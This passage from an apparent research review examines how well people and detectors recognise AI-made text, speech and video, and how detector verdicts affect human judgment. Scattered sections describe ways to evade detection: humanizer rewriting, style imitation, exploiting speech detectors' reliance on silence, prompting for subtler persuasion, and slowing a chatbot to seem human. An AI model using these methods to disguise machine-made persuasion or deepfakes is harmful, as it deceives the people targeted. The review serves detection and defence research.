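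Feedback didn't change readers' average confidence, which was a little over 4 on a seven-point scale in both groups. Without feedback, readers made the most mistakes when they were most certain (p = 0.004), and at the top of the scale they were right less than half the time. With feedback, their most confident answers were usually correct, but the link between confidence and accuracy fell short of significance (p = 0.086). Feedback clearly stopped readers from being most confident when they were most often wrong, but it may not have made their confidence a reliable guide to accuracy.

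Readers made many of their mistakes because they tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. In about 70% of pairs, they found the synthetic passage easier to read. Feedback weakened this assumption but did not eliminate it. Some people who received no feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they had settled on a bad rule and nothing prompted them to drop it.

It isn't clear why feedback worked here when it had failed with the online profiles. The side-by-side format may have helped, since a reader who has just learned the answer can compare the two passages and see which features marked the machine-written one. Milička and colleagues also used a newer model, whose style may have been easier to recognise.

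Frequent AI users did no better than anyone else in the Czech experiment, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, but the two groups of frequent users may differ. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day counts as a frequent user but may not pay attention to its prose. Russell's readers used AI for writing and editing, so they often read text whose source they already knew, which amounts to steady feedback. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it.

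### Writers who expect a detector

How human a text seems also depends on what its author did with the AI. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people with access to the same chatbot write short opinion pieces for and against remote work. Tabach warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their submissions. Then 251 judges read pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". Over 1,999 comparisons, they picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time.

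The experiment tested whether a warning makes writers produce text that seems more human. The percentages don't measure accuracy, because most writers in both groups had pasted in the chatbot's text nearly word for word, so the question had no right answer in most pairs.

The evidence that warning writers made their text seem more human is weak. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked this person's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without that writer, the split shrinks to about 52% against 48%, which could plausibly be due to chance. Tabach's significance test also treats every comparison as independent, although all of them involve the same 41 documents. A couple of naturally lively writers in the warned group could create the same gap. The high scores for the one person who wrote without the chatbot may be more interesting, since they suggest that judges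 can often tell unaided writing from pasted chatbot text.

### Guessing who wrote an argument

Tabach's judges read arguments, but nobody measured whether the arguments convinced them. Participants in *A moral Turing test* read written justifications of moral judgments, which are also close to persuasion. They were only weakly able to tell which justifications came from a language model. Length, typos and use of the first person affected how often they succeeded.

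People recognise machine-written text better when they converse with the machine. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another participant, then said which they thought they had faced. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser, either GPT-5 or another person, who argued for an assigned answer that was sometimes false. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the reported rates.

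| Experiment | AI partners called AI | Human partners called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | about 75% | 48% | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Jones and colleagues | 94% | 53% | 1.5 | −0.8 |

The 94% overstates how well participants could tell AI from humans, because more than half of those who had talked to a human also said "AI". With equal numbers of human and AI partners, participants in Jones's experiment would have been right about 70% of the time, and those in Salvi's about 64%. Both figures are well above what untrained readers manage with short passages. But people in these chats are so suspicious that a person arguing sincerely has about an even chance of being taken for a machine.

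In *AI-human hybrid conversations (2026)*, participants couldn't reliably tell whether a group discussion included an AI, and 61% of those in all-human groups believed that one of the other members was an AI.

A high recognition rate is weak evidence that people can recognise machine-written text unless the study also includes human-written text for comparison. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots (2026)* reports that 98% of participants who had talked with a persuasive chatbot, and had seen no label, said afterwards that it was an AI. But nobody in the experiment talked to a person, so a participant who assumed that every chat partner is an AI would always have been right. This assumption may have been common, since 29.5% of the same group remembered seeing an AI label that had never appeared.

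People could identify the AI and still be persuaded by it. In Jones's experiment, GPT-5 won agreement in 83% of conversations and human advisers in 65%, even though nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 identified it. The question about identity came at the end, so some participants may have recognised the AI only after it had persuaded them. Only nine people took GPT-5 for a human, too few to show whether they were easier to convince.

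Salvi and colleagues found that people who believed they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than people who believed they had debated a human. The belief may have made it easier to concede, or people may have concluded from the quality of the arguments that a machine had made them, and the experiment can't show which.

### Why a chat can reveal more than a post

In a chat, people can judge a writer's speed as well as style, whereas readers of a finished post can't see how long it took to write. GPT-5 and the human advisers in Jones's experiment left similar gaps between messages, about half a minute, but GPT-5's messages were four times as long. Assuming about five characters per word, GPT-5 produced roughly 100 words a minute, including the time a person would need to read and think, compared with about 21 for the human advisers.

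*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between AI models and human persuaders, including champion debaters. The debaters took 95 seconds per reply and wrote 54 words, while the AI models started almost instantly and wrote 294. The models also made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, more than a person could easily look up and type in the time. The same density of facts is less suspicious in a post, because a human author might have spent hours on research.

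Long conversations also contain more text to judge. In signal detection theory, n independent pieces of equally good evidence multiply d′ by √n. Czech readers without feedback had a d′ of about 0.2 when judging pairs of 100-word passages. Six replies of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, or about 18 such passages, which would raise d′ to around 0.8. This calculation is idealised because replies from one author are not independent, and extra text won't help a reader who is relying on the wrong cue.

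Style also affects how well people recognise machine-written text. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Its texts were shorter than the human ones, but people still recognised it about three times in four. Its sentences were harder to read and more analytical, and it used "I" less often. Participants associated easy-to-read text with human opponents. They were right in these debates, but the same assumption misled the Czech readers, so a cue that works on one model in one setting can fail on another.

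Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how human their partner seemed, though not whether it was an AI. When the AI was held to the length and pace of the debaters' replies, ratings of its human-likeness rose by 7.5 points out of 100. The number of factual claims fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI moved people's attitudes 4.2 points less than it did without these limits. So the features that may reveal a persuasive chatbot also help make it persuasive, and an operator who wants to hide the machine has to give up some of its influence. Even with these limits, the AI was still as persuasive as elite debaters who had spent about eight hours being coached to beat it.

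## How reliable are the detectors?

On plain machine-written text, the best commercial detectors are far more accurate than most readers, and they almost never flag writing from before ChatGPT as AI-written. They do much worse when an AI has edited a person's draft or imitated a particular author. Speech detectors also do well in the laboratory, and the detector in Müller and Choong's listening game was right 94.5% of the time. But speech detectors can become much less accurate when the voice generator, microphone or phone line is unfamiliar.

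All of these programs check whether AI generated the content. Detecting persuasion is a different task, and the language models researchers have tried on it are much less accurate.

### How detectors work

Some text detectors measure how predictable each word is. A language model processes the passage from left to right and gives a probability for each word, based on the words before it. After "thank you for your", for instance, "patience" is likely and "turnip" is not. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the n words in the passage:

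score = (1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

Language models write by choosing likely words, so their text tends to be more predictable than human text. But a routine thank-you letter is predictable even when a person writes it.

Newer methods are designed to correct for this. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the words are more probable than the alternatives a model would typically have chosen in the same places. Binoculars compares the probabilities from two language models, which helps when an odd subject makes every word improbable. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) classes both as "zero-shot" detectors, meaning that they need no training on labelled examples.

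Other text detectors are classifiers. A developer collects many passages of known origin and adjusts a neural network until it gives high scores to the AI passages and low scores to the human ones. The developer doesn't specify which features the network should use, so it may use any difference between the two collections, including differences that have nothing to do with AI.

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built classifiers from 30 measurable features of language and tested them on two public benchmarks. The best F1 scores were 0.97 and 0.80. F1 combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The classifiers did much worse on texts from a different source or generator, and the most useful features differed between the benchmarks. In the first benchmark, much of the human writing was fiction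 or came from authors who were deliberately disguising their style. A classifier could do well there by learning what is unusual about those texts, which wouldn't help it judge a product review.

A general-purpose chatbot can also serve as a detector. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the newest commercial language models match purpose-built detectors. One of these models costs $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram, a leading commercial classifier.

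Speech detectors work in two stages (King, 2026, *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*). A feature extractor turns the recording into a series of numbers that describe the sound from moment to moment, and a classifier turns those numbers into a score. Engineers used to design the features by hand. Many recent systems instead use a large network that first learned general patterns of speech from genuine recordings and was then trained further on real and fake clips.

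Watermarking requires the company that runs the generator to add a hidden pattern to its output, which matching software can later check for. A scammer can use a model without a watermark, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person was speaking. King calls audio watermarking a mature technology but says it is hard to know how many speech services use it. In text, paraphrasing can weaken the pattern.

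### Plain machine-written text

Jabarian and Imas tested how well detectors handle unedited text from language models. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres from Amazon reviews to novels. Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, similar in length and content. Jabarian and Imas scored all the texts with three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and RoBERTa, an older open-source classifier trained on GPT-2 output.

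The table gives the error rates at a threshold of 0.5, followed by the share of AI passages missed when Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to meet a cap on the false positive rate. The ranges cover the four language models.

| Detector | Human passages flagged, threshold 0.5 | AI passages missed, threshold 0.5 | AI passages missed, 0.5% cap | AI passages missed, 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
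| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

At a threshold of 0.5, RoBERTa flags nearly everything, so it seems to catch nearly everything. It is useless under the cap, which stops it from flagging so much.

GPTZero flagged about 14 human passages as AI at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, apparently because it gave them the same near-certain scores as real AI text. A false-positive cap of 0.5% allows only nine such errors in a sample of this size, so GPTZero could meet it only by flagging nothing. A cap of 1% allows 19, and under that cap GPTZero did very well. Because of those few passages, it looked either excellent or worthless depending on the cap, which is a reason to test several caps before rejecting a detector.

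Originality.ai missed 37% of the Claude Opus 4 passages at a threshold of 0.5, while flagging almost no human text. Much of this was due to the threshold, since allowing 1% false positives cut the misses to 14%. In a later comparison of seven detectors, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that Originality.ai was instead unusually likely to label human text as AI at the same 0.5 threshold. The texts differed and the product may have changed, so a buyer can't assume that a published error rate will hold for their own material.

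Pangram came first in both comparisons. It had no false positives in 1,992 passages, though its true rate could be as high as about 0.15%. It also flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). If 1% of texts are synthetic, most flags would be correct even at a false positive rate of 0.15%, whereas most were wrong at the 5% rate in the earlier essay example.

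#### Short passages

Many persuasive messages are short, so detectors' accuracy on short passages matters. The novel excerpts in the audit averaged nearly 1,000 words and the Amazon reviews about 80. With the best threshold for each genre, Pangram made no mistakes on novels or résumés and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human-written Amazon reviews as AI. Originality.ai flagged 1.7% of those reviews and GPTZero 2.4%. These are best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they tested the detectors on.

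They also analyzed passages of fewer than 50 words separately, about the length of a text message. Pangram flagged 1.9% of the human Amazon reviews in this group and missed at most 1.5% of the synthetic ones. GPTZero flagged 3.0% and missed up to 13.4%. Originality.ai did not score some passages because they were too short. The worst result was GPTZero missing 44% of the very short news items by Claude Opus 4, but the percentages imply that there were only nine such items.

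Some of the short synthetic passages may also have been unusually easy to detect. In one printed example, Claude declines to write a joke about people with dwarfism and offers to help with other wordplay. Flagging that passage counts as a correct detection, but it is little evidence of how well the detector would do on a fake review.

The overall figures probably overstate the detectors' accuracy for a similar reason. Half of the human-written passages came from pre-2000 novels on Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, and a few were so old-fashioned that they had no full stops. Current chatbot prose is easy to distinguish from writing like this. The results for reviews and blogs are a better guide to how well the detectors work on persuasive messages online.

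#### New models and borrowed styles

A detector's accuracy can also drop without users noticing when a new language model comes out. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that Pangram did worse on abstracts by GPT-5.4 than on those by other models until an update in May 2026, after which its accuracy rose sharply.

Newer models can also imitate a particular writer. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages that GPT-5.5 wrote from simple prompts and on passages that copied a specific author's style, using 297 of each. The detectors caught nearly all of the plain passages but missed up to one in five of the imitations, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In scientific writing they missed 24% to 29%. Someone who wants a message to sound like a known columnist or the recipient's boss would presumably ask for this kind of imitation.

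### Edited and polished text

Many people use AI to revise their own writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested how detectors classify such text. They ran 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology through Pangram and GPTZero at a threshold of 0.5. About half the abstracts were from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025.

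Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older abstracts. Of the 336 recent ones, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Karr and colleagues don't count these flags as proven false positives, because nobody knows which of the recent abstracts were written with AI.

Flag rates varied widely by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts but 26.6% of those in theology. Karr and colleagues suggest that detectors respond to the long words and academic vocabulary of the humanities and social sciences, and they found that such words were associated with higher scores. However, that analysis mixed the original abstracts with AI rewrites of them, so it can't show that human-written theology abstracts score high.

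The older abstracts are better evidence on this point. If Pangram wrongly flagged ordinary theological prose at a rate near 26.6%, it should have flagged about 20 of the 74 older theology abstracts, but it flagged none. Either many recent authors had help from AI, or academic prose has moved towards the style of chatbots. AI help seems the more likely explanation for most of the flags, but a detector can't tell which explanation applies to an individual author.

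Karr and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract. The prompt asked it to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes further than correcting grammar. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished older abstracts and 80% of the polished recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. When Gemini wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram missed about 3% of them and GPTZero missed about 15%.

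The flags on polished abstracts are correct if the user wants to know whether a machine chose the words, but misleading if the user wants to know who did the thinking. A charity that writes its own appeal and asks a chatbot to tidy it could get the same result as a spammer who had a chatbot invent everything.

Some detectors also have a "mixed" label, but using it leads to more errors. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled human essays "AI". Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI use, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when low-confidence verdicts were included.

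Some software rewrites AI text to help it avoid detection. After such rewriting, more than 96% of the AI abstracts in Karr's experiment passed both detectors. Pangram had done much better against a different rewriting tool in Jabarian and Imas's audit, where it missed at most 5%, so a detector that resists one tool may still miss text rewritten by another. In Karr's data, someone who openly used AI for polishing was far more likely to be flagged than someone who disguised a fully synthetic text. This supports Karr's advice not to treat a score as sufficient evidence of misconduct.

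#### Human editing

Human editors can change a detector's score too. Park and colleagues obtained 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers from Wordvice, a professional editing company, each in its original and edited form. They ran both versions through 13 public detectors at a threshold of 0.5. Of the pairs, 104,752 dated from 2018 to 2022, so almost any flag on those was a false positive.

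On the unedited documents from those years, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for a method based on how highly a language model ranks each word. Editing raised the rate for Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered it for MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. (Another table in the paper gives somewhat different sizes for these changes, but the same directions.) Heavier editing generally went with larger shifts in score. Since the author and the content stayed the same, these detectors must be responding partly to style.

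The extreme false positive rates are less informative. Park and colleagues converted very different kinds of score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for all of them, but a measure of predictability has no natural midpoint. A false positive rate of 100% therefore mainly shows that 0.5 was the wrong threshold for that method. The 0.0% for Binoculars is also hard to interpret, because the study included no AI-written text and a detector that never flags anything would get the same score.

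The study didn't include any commercial detectors, so it doesn't contradict the good results for Pangram. One of its three authors works for Wordvice, which has an interest in how detectors treat edited prose. The finding still matters for persuasive text, because campaign letters and advertisements often go through several rounds of professional editing. An organisation that plans to screen such material with a free detector should first test the detector on edited human text.

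### Speech from unfamiliar generators and devices

Researchers usually report a speech detector's equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%.

Detectors' error rates vary widely. In the ASVspoof 5 challenge, whose test clips came from generators absent from the training data, the best system had an equal error rate of 2.59% and one of the organisers' baseline systems had 29.12%. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a detector company's paper, summarises earlier studies in which detectors trained only on the 2019 edition of ASVspoof had equal error rates of roughly 19% to 39% on newer collections. Players of the 2026 listening game had a d′ of 0.92, which corresponds to an equal error rate of about 32%. They heard different clips, so the comparison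 is rough, but a detector trained on old fakes may be no better than an ordinary listener.

King considers unfamiliar generators the hardest problem in the field. A detector trained on known fakes learns to recognise the flaws of the generators that made them, and a new generator may not share those flaws. "One-class" detectors instead learn mainly what genuine speech is like and treat anything that departs from it as suspect. They have done well on older ASVspoof data, though developers still need some fakes to tune them.

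King finished reviewing the literature in March 2025 and has made only minor changes since. Newer work suggests that recording conditions can matter even more than an unfamiliar generator. *ReplayFactor* (2026) tests a detector on speech that has been played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Its accuracy was 96.95% on unfamiliar generators, 83.00% on unfamiliar devices and 73.75% when both were unfamiliar. A scam call could easily combine the two, with a voice from a new generator reaching the victim through a cheap phone. *GLAD* (2026), which describes another detector, lists new generators in heavy background noise as an unsolved problem. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) points out that there is little evidence yet on how to build one detector that works across such varied conditions.

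#### What speech detectors respond to

A speech detector may base its score on something other than the voice. In the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof datasets, genuine clips tended to have longer silences at the start and end than fake ones. A detector could do well on those clips partly by measuring the silence, which wouldn't help with a phone call. King warns that machine learning will exploit any such flaw in a dataset and produce results that look better than they should.

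Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, examined three modern detectors with similar accuracy on ASVspoof 5. For each recording, they calculated how much each moment moved the score towards "fake" or "genuine", using average genuine speech as the baseline. Three researchers then listened to the most influential moments in 100 recordings and noted what they heard.

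The three detectors relied on different cues. AASIST responded mostly to silence and background sound, and often treated an unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake. CA-MHFA responded to individual speech sounds, especially "s" and similar consonants. SLS often relied on the edges of words, such as an ending without natural reverberation. Natural breathing made all three more likely to classify speech as genuine, so a fake with convincing breaths could go undetected. Breathing was also the cue associated with slightly better performance among Ivory's listeners.

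To check these explanations, Staněk and colleagues replaced most of the information about silent moments with an average of genuine silence. AASIST, at its original threshold, then accepted 99.99% of the fakes, up from about 4%. SLS accepted 47%, while CA-MHFA's results hardly changed.

AASIST's equal error rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%, so it could still separate fake from genuine clips almost as well as before. It did so badly because nearly all the scores had fallen below the old threshold. A laboratory could correct this by choosing a new threshold. A bank or phone company that had set its threshold in advance would miss almost every fake, and couldn't have predicted this from the equal error rate.

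All three detectors also had trouble with compressed audio. Many of their most confident mistakes involved heavily compressed recordings, including genuine speech that they took for fake. The formats included AMR and Opus, which are common in mobile and internet calls, so a detector may flag a genuine call because of its audio quality. In a separate test, evening out the loud and quiet parts of the recordings raised the share of genuine clips flagged from 4–5% to 8–12%. Combining the three detectors only lowered the equal error rate to 3.8%, from 4.0% for the best one alone, probably because they share the weakness with compression.

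### Detecting persuasion instead of origin

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, built a benchmark called Persuaficial to test whether persuasion is harder for software to recognise when an AI wrote it. They started with human-written texts that earlier researchers had labelled persuasive or not, taken from news articles, diplomats' social media posts and a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Four language models then paraphrased each persuasive text, rewrote it with subtler persuasion and again with stronger persuasion, and wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary. This produced about 65,000 texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

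The detectors were the same kind of language model, prompted to classify a text as persuasive or not. The table shows F1 scores for two of them on the English news texts, along with the score for labeling every text "persuasive".

| Detector | Human originals | Paraphrased | Subtler | Stronger | Written freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
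| Always "persuasive" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Across all the English texts and four detectors, F1 was on average 20% lower for the subtle rewrites than for the human originals, but 5% higher for the stronger rewrites and 10% higher for the texts written freely. The other five languages showed the same pattern. Models apparently overuse the obvious signs of persuasion unless they are told to be subtle. The stronger rewrites contained more comparatives and superlatives than the human texts, while the subtle ones contained more plain statements and more uses of "might".

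Even the scores on human writing are modest. On the Reddit texts, none of the four detectors did noticeably better than always answering "persuasive". The labels may be part of the problem, since presumably nearly everyone on that forum is trying to persuade someone.

The drop for subtle persuasion is large. GPT-4.1 Mini caught less than half as many of the subtle news rewrites as of the human originals, assuming the non-persuasive texts were the same in every comparison, as the design implies. But some of the rewrites may have been less persuasive, in which case missing them was not entirely a mistake. Trained annotators checked a sample of the synthetic texts and nearly always agreed that they contained persuasion and followed the instructions, but nobody measured whether the texts changed readers' minds.

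It is also doubtful that AI authorship caused the drop. The models were told to make the persuasion "more subtle and harder to detect", and no human writers received the same instructions. Paraphrasing, which changed the author but was meant to keep the level of persuasion, lowered F1 by less than 1% on average. A skilled human editor might hide persuasion just as well, though an AI can do it very cheaply for thousands of messages.

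## Are people more accurate when they see a detector's verdict?

In experiments on text, speech and video, people usually recognised AI-made material more accurately with a detector's help. But in the speech and video experiments, which also reported the detector's own accuracy, people would have scored higher by simply copying the detector. All of these experiments tested whether people could tell that material was AI-made, not whether they could resist being persuaded by it. There have been few such experiments, especially on text by current models.

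### Text: colouring the predictable words

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, tested a tool that colours each word by how predictable it is. A language model ranks every possible next word, and the tool colours the actual word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000, and purple if lower. A passage with almost no red or purple probably came from a machine, but the tool gives no verdict, so readers must interpret the colours themselves.

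Thirty-five students on a university course in language processing judged five texts without the colours, took a short tutorial, and then judged five more with the colours, under a 90-second limit. Each set contained two passages by GPT-2 (OpenAI's language model of that year), one by the *Washington Post*'s automatic reporting system, and two from the *New York Times*. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%.

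Three of every five texts were machine-made, so a student who always answered "machine" would have scored 60%. The colours must therefore have done more than make students suspicious. Some of the improvement could still have come from the tutorial or from practice, because students always judged texts without the colours first, and no group judged the later texts without them. The starting figure is also uncertain. Gehrmann and colleagues report how often students trusted each kind of text, and those rates imply that students were right about 47% of the time without the colours.

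The students may have done worse than a program that only counted the colours. Gehrmann and colleagues built one with an AUC of 0.87, which is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen human one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). If the scores for human and machine texts follow bell curves of equal width, and the two kinds are equally common, that corresponds to about 79% accuracy. The comparison is rough because the program was tested on different texts.

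There are good reasons to doubt that the result holds for current models. GLTR works only if the generator keeps choosing words near the top of its own list. The GPT-2 passages in the experiment came from a setting that favours likely words. A model that samples more freely, or imitates a columnist with an odd vocabulary, would produce more words that GLTR marks red or purple. Gehrmann and colleagues also warned that text looks different when it continues from an opening that the tool can't see, and almost all chatbot text now answers a prompt that the reader never sees. Another tool from the same period, the RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output, missed over 99% of newer models' text once Jabarian and Imas capped its false alarms.

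Newer experiments on aided reading are scarce. Fu and Hanaki (2025), in *Paying AI to Detect AI*, asked people to estimate how much of a news article an AI had written, with help from either a ChatGPT-based detector or other participants. The detector helped no more than the other participants did, though people were willing to pay more for it. On articles by GPT-4o, people did better than the detector. Because the detector was poor, the study leaves open how much a good one would help.

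*Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) describes a detector that, like GLTR, leaves the decision to the reader. It marks the "tells" in a passage and explains why each one suggests a human or machine author. Its AUC was 0.927, and its explanations won 72.3% of comparisons on qualities such as concreteness and plausibility. But a plausible explanation may not help a reader judge who wrote the text. The most useful experiment would show ordinary readers the verdicts of one of the best commercial classifiers on text by current models, and compare the readers' accuracy with the classifier's.

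### Speech: asking the caller to whisper

The best evidence on speech comes from *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024). Its scenario is a bank employee taking a call from someone who sounds like a customer but may be an impostor using software that turns one voice into another in real time. The employee can ask the caller to do something slightly odd, such as whisper a sentence, speak through a cupped hand or talk over music. Genuine callers can do this easily, but the software has to reproduce an unusual sound at once and often garbles it. The employee chooses the sentence during the call, so the impostor can't record an answer in advance.

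A program then scores the caller's response:

score = ⅓ × [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)]

C is 1 if the caller did the task and 0 otherwise, W is the share of the sentence's word information that was lost, and R is a rating out of 5 for how natural the speech sounds. The program classifies the voice as fake if the score is above 0.25. Across 1.6 million converted recordings and 18,600 genuine ones, the score's AUC was 0.56 for ordinary speech but averaged 0.887 for the ten most useful tasks.

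Mittal and colleagues played short recordings to 91 listeners. Half the recordings were fake, and all the fakes were hard ones that sounded natural and closely matched the voice they imitated. Listeners first answered "real" or "fake" and said how confident they were. Then they saw the program's verdict and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 72.6% to 79.4%. The program alone scored 87.7%, and the researchers had told the listeners this figure.

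The listeners gave 8,372 answers. The table shows what they did when they disagreed with the program.

| | Switched to the program's answer | Kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Listener wrong, program right | 781 | 939 |
| Listener right, program wrong | 216 | 510 |

Listeners who switched to the detector's verdict corrected 781 answers and spoiled 216, a net gain of 565, or just under seven points of accuracy. When they disagreed with the detector and kept their own answers, they were wrong 939 times and right 510 times. Had they always switched, they would have gained another five points and scored about 84.5%. That is a little below the advertised 87.7%, perhaps because the two figures cover different sets of recordings.

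A verdict also made people who already agreed with it more confident, by eight or nine points on average, whether the shared answer was right or wrong. Some listeners saw a short reason with the verdict, such as a mismatch between the spoken words and the script, but this made no difference. Listeners corrected 42.4% of their mistakes when they saw a reason and 43.0% when they didn't.

The odd tasks seem to have helped more than the verdicts did. On ordinary speech, listeners scored 52.2% alone and 66.7% with the program. When the speaker had a hand cupped over the mouth, they scored 84.9% without the program. A bank choosing only one of these measures might therefore do better to train its staff to ask speakers to perform a task. The 66.7% is hard to explain, since a program with an AUC of 0.56 should have been almost no help. The program must have done much better on the recordings chosen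 for this test than on the full collection.

#### Letting the software overrule people

Mittal and colleagues then calculated how accurate the decisions would be if the program's verdict replaced a listener's whenever the program's confidence was higher. They measured the program's confidence by how far its score was from 0.25, then rescaled it because it tended to be lower than people's even though the program was more accurate. At the setting they highlight, listeners made 56% of the decisions, the program's verdict was used for the rest, and accuracy was 84.5%.

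The researchers present this as evidence that people and machines have complementary strengths. The result doesn't show complementarity in the stricter sense, because 84.5% is below the program's reported 87.7% and about equal to what listeners would have scored by always switching. The arrangement may still appeal to a bank that wants its staff to make most of the decisions, since it recovers nearly all the accuracy that would otherwise be lost. But the researchers chose the setting using the same answers they used to measure its accuracy, so accuracy on new calls could be lower.

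It is also unclear how well this would work on a real scam call. The listeners heard recordings of prepared sentences, not a caller making excuses or begging them to hurry. Mittal and colleagues had not tested their method against commercial voice cloners such as ElevenLabs, whose clones listeners find especially hard to recognise.

Other experiments on aided listening are hard to find. In the 2021 listening game by Müller and colleagues, players saw an AI's answer after each clip, but they were competing against it and could not revise their own answers.

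### Video: the largest experiment

Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, ran a much larger experiment with video. They showed people ten-second clips of unknown actors making uncontroversial statements. Software had altered the face in half of the clips. Viewers had to rely on what they saw, because neither the sound nor the subject helped them identify the fakes. After each clip, they used a slider to show how confident they were that it was genuine or fake. They then saw how likely the clip was to be fake according to the model that had won a million-dollar detection contest, and could change their answer.

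The 304 people recruited for the experiment were right 66% of the time before they saw the model's prediction and 73% afterwards. They typically spent 22 seconds on their first answer and three seconds reconsidering it. Their main weakness was missing fakes: they caught only 57% unaided, compared with 84% for the model. Another 9,188 people who found the website on their own were right 69% of the time without help.

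#### Did the pairs beat the model?

On average, recruited viewers who saw the model's prediction were still less accurate than the model alone. The prediction raised their accuracy by seven points, to 73%, but the model was right on 80% of the same 50 clips. According to the paper's abstract, participants with access to the model's prediction were more accurate than either people or the model alone, but this is true only of the whole crowd. When Groh and colleagues averaged all the aided answers to each clip, the averages separated real from fake better than the model did at every false positive rate.

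The same model was right on 65% of the 4,000 clips in the contest's final test. Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Misinformation*, compare that 65% with the aided viewers' 73%, which makes the pair look eight points better than the model alone. But the two figures come from different sets of clips, and the model was right on 80% of the 50 clips the viewers saw. Its accuracy is also sometimes given as 78% on 54 clips. That figure probably includes four extra clips of political leaders, since 40 of 50 plus two of four is 42 of 54, or 78%.

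#### What wrong predictions did

After seeing the model's prediction, viewers became 10.4 points more accurate on the 40 clips that the model got right and 2.7 points less accurate on the other ten. The 2.7-point drop probably understates the harm of a wrong verdict, because the rates that Groh and colleagues report imply that the model was wrong on only three of those ten clips and gave even odds on the other seven.

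Accuracy fell much more when the model was confidently wrong. The experiment also included one deepfake each of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, and the model gave them a 2% and an 8% chance of being fake. After seeing these estimates, many viewers abandoned a correct answer, and accuracy fell from 56% to 34% on the Kim clip and from 70% to 55% on the Putin clip. Viewers could have considered whether these men speak English or would say such things, which the model could not do.

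A rough calculation from these figures suggests that average accuracy isn't enough to judge whether a detector is worth showing to people. It also matters how confident the detector is when it is wrong. Suppose the model had been right only 65% of the time, as on the full set of clips, and that each correct prediction still added 10.4 points. Viewers would have gained about six points overall if its mistakes had been as mild as those on the ten clips, but almost nothing if they had been as damaging as those on the two leaders. The estimate of damage rests on only two unusual videos.

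Groh and colleagues had told viewers that half the clips were fake. Following the model's flags would be riskier where fakes are rare.

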